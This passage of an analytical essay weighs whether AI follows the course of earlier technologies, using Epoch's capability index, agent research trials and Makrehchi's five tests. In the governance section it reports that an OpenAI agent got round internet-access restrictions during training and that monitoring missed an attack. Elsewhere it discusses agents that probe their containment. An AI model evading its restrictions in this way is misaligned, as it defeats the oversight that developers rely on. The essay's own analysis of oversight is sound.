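Measures of progress do not show a doubling either. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster. These scores are evidence against a runaway loop so far. They are a poor guide to the effect of the work that Claude was leading in August, because models released by September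 came from earlier research.

Attempts to have AI do research alone have gone badly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Two papers are a very small sample, and the models have improved since. For now, though, AI seems to do well only at the parts of research where someone else has already decided what is worth doing.

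If k did rise above 1, it would mainly undermine the inference that institutions will have time to respond. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would not provide that time, because the whole loop could run inside a few companies. Part of the lesson from reactors would still apply. Reactor operators measure k continuously and keep control rods ready to lower it, and an AI company could likewise decide in advance how much acceleration would make it pause.

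### Can "AI is different" be refuted?

In 2026, critics objected to arguments like these on the grounds that a believer in the risk can answer any precedent that suggests the risk is low by saying that AI is different. The believer can dismiss past technologies because none was superintelligent, and bottlenecks because a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round them. Since nobody has specified the future system in any detail, the believer can also suppose that it differs from earlier technologies in whatever way suits the argument. If no observation could change such a belief, that would explain why people who know the same facts give estimates of the chance of disaster as far apart as 1 and 50 per cent.

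The critics add that such predictions have a poor record. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery or how much the internet added to economic output. They argue that if we can't explain past events, we should not trust a deduction about a machine that nobody has built.

Critics are right that some writers on AI risk rely on claims like "a superintelligence would find a way", which is not an argument about any particular safeguard. But if historians can't say why societies absorbed the internet, that is also a reason to doubt that the same causes will lead societies to absorb AI.

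Some questions about AI lack an adequate precedent. The history of electricity is a good guide to how quickly firms adopt new equipment, but not to whether AI will be able to do all the mental work that people do, because no earlier technology had a plausible way of doing it. Many predictions of a drastic break have been wrong, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that someone who always reasoned from this would have to conclude that no change can ever be larger than the largest so far, and would have been wrong about farming and industry.

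The claim that AI is a normal technology can also be framed in a way that makes it impossible to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than people using AI. According to the reply, this is true almost by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves the people using it, and the same could be said of any technology.

Both sides of the debate over whether AI is "different" or "normal" can avoid the problem by making claims about causes instead. For example, engineers can test the claim that safeguards that stop accidents may not stop AI agents, because agents look for gaps in their containment. The claim would be much weaker if companies ran millions of agents on impossible tasks in well-built environments and none tried to get out.

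### Makrehchi's tests in 2026

Makrehchi proposed five tests for use in disputes over whether AI is following the course of earlier technologies. One of them concerns how quickly institutions adapt.

| Test | AI is on the usual course if | A break is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple trends keep predicting performance | Predictions suddenly fail in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People still direct how AI systems improve | Systems materially improve themselves without human oversight |
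| Governance | Audits, adversarial tests and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit AI | Synthetic data and plentiful computing power remove the limits |
| Absorption | Labour markets, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The forecastability test favours the usual course, since Epoch's index has stayed close to its trend. Scores on individual benchmarks are less predictable. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One such jump does not show that prediction has failed in many fields. But the forecastability test has a flaw, because a process with k steady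 at 1.1 would be perfectly predictable and would still run away. A better warning sign would be a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, for example to 28 points a year on Epoch's index.

AI does not improve itself without human oversight, so it has not met this condition for a break with the earlier technologies either. People supervise the research that Claude leads, and agents working alone have produced poor results. But the condition is too strict. Staff might approve every step of a self-improvement loop that was moving too quickly for them to understand, and the condition would still not be met.

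The governance test gives the most worrying result. OpenAI's monitoring missed the July attack, and the company says it improved the monitoring afterwards. On 20 September another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training, as Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Klonick recounts that the Trump administration also intervened in June, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. But that power concerns what companies release, and both OpenAI incidents happened before release.

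Two incidents can't show whether harm is growing faster than oversight. The nuclear industry can calculate accidents per reactor-year because it knows how many reactors have run and for how long. AI companies would have to publish a comparable figure, such as serious incidents per million hours of agent operation. If that rate fell while the number of agents grew, governance would be working, although the total number of incidents could still rise. For example, if the rate fell to a tenth of its earlier level while agents ran for 20 times as many hours, the number of incidents would double.

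Resources still limit AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, mostly on the data centres AI needs, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). They would not spend that much if these resources were plentiful. Because the limit is rising so quickly, it slows AI down but does not hold it at any particular level. It also restricts the training of new models much more than the copying of existing ones, as the comparison between chips and uranium showed.

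So far, the labour market is absorbing AI much as it absorbed earlier technologies. The gap for young workers widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that rate, it would take another seven years to reach 50 per cent, which would give universities and employers time to respond. Law looks worse, since the EU has postponed rules it had already agreed. But legislators can choose to delay without being overwhelmed, and Makrehchi's test would need to distinguish the two. The test would also have to be repeated, because the labour market has had years to adapt to models that help with tasks but has not yet faced models that can do most jobs.
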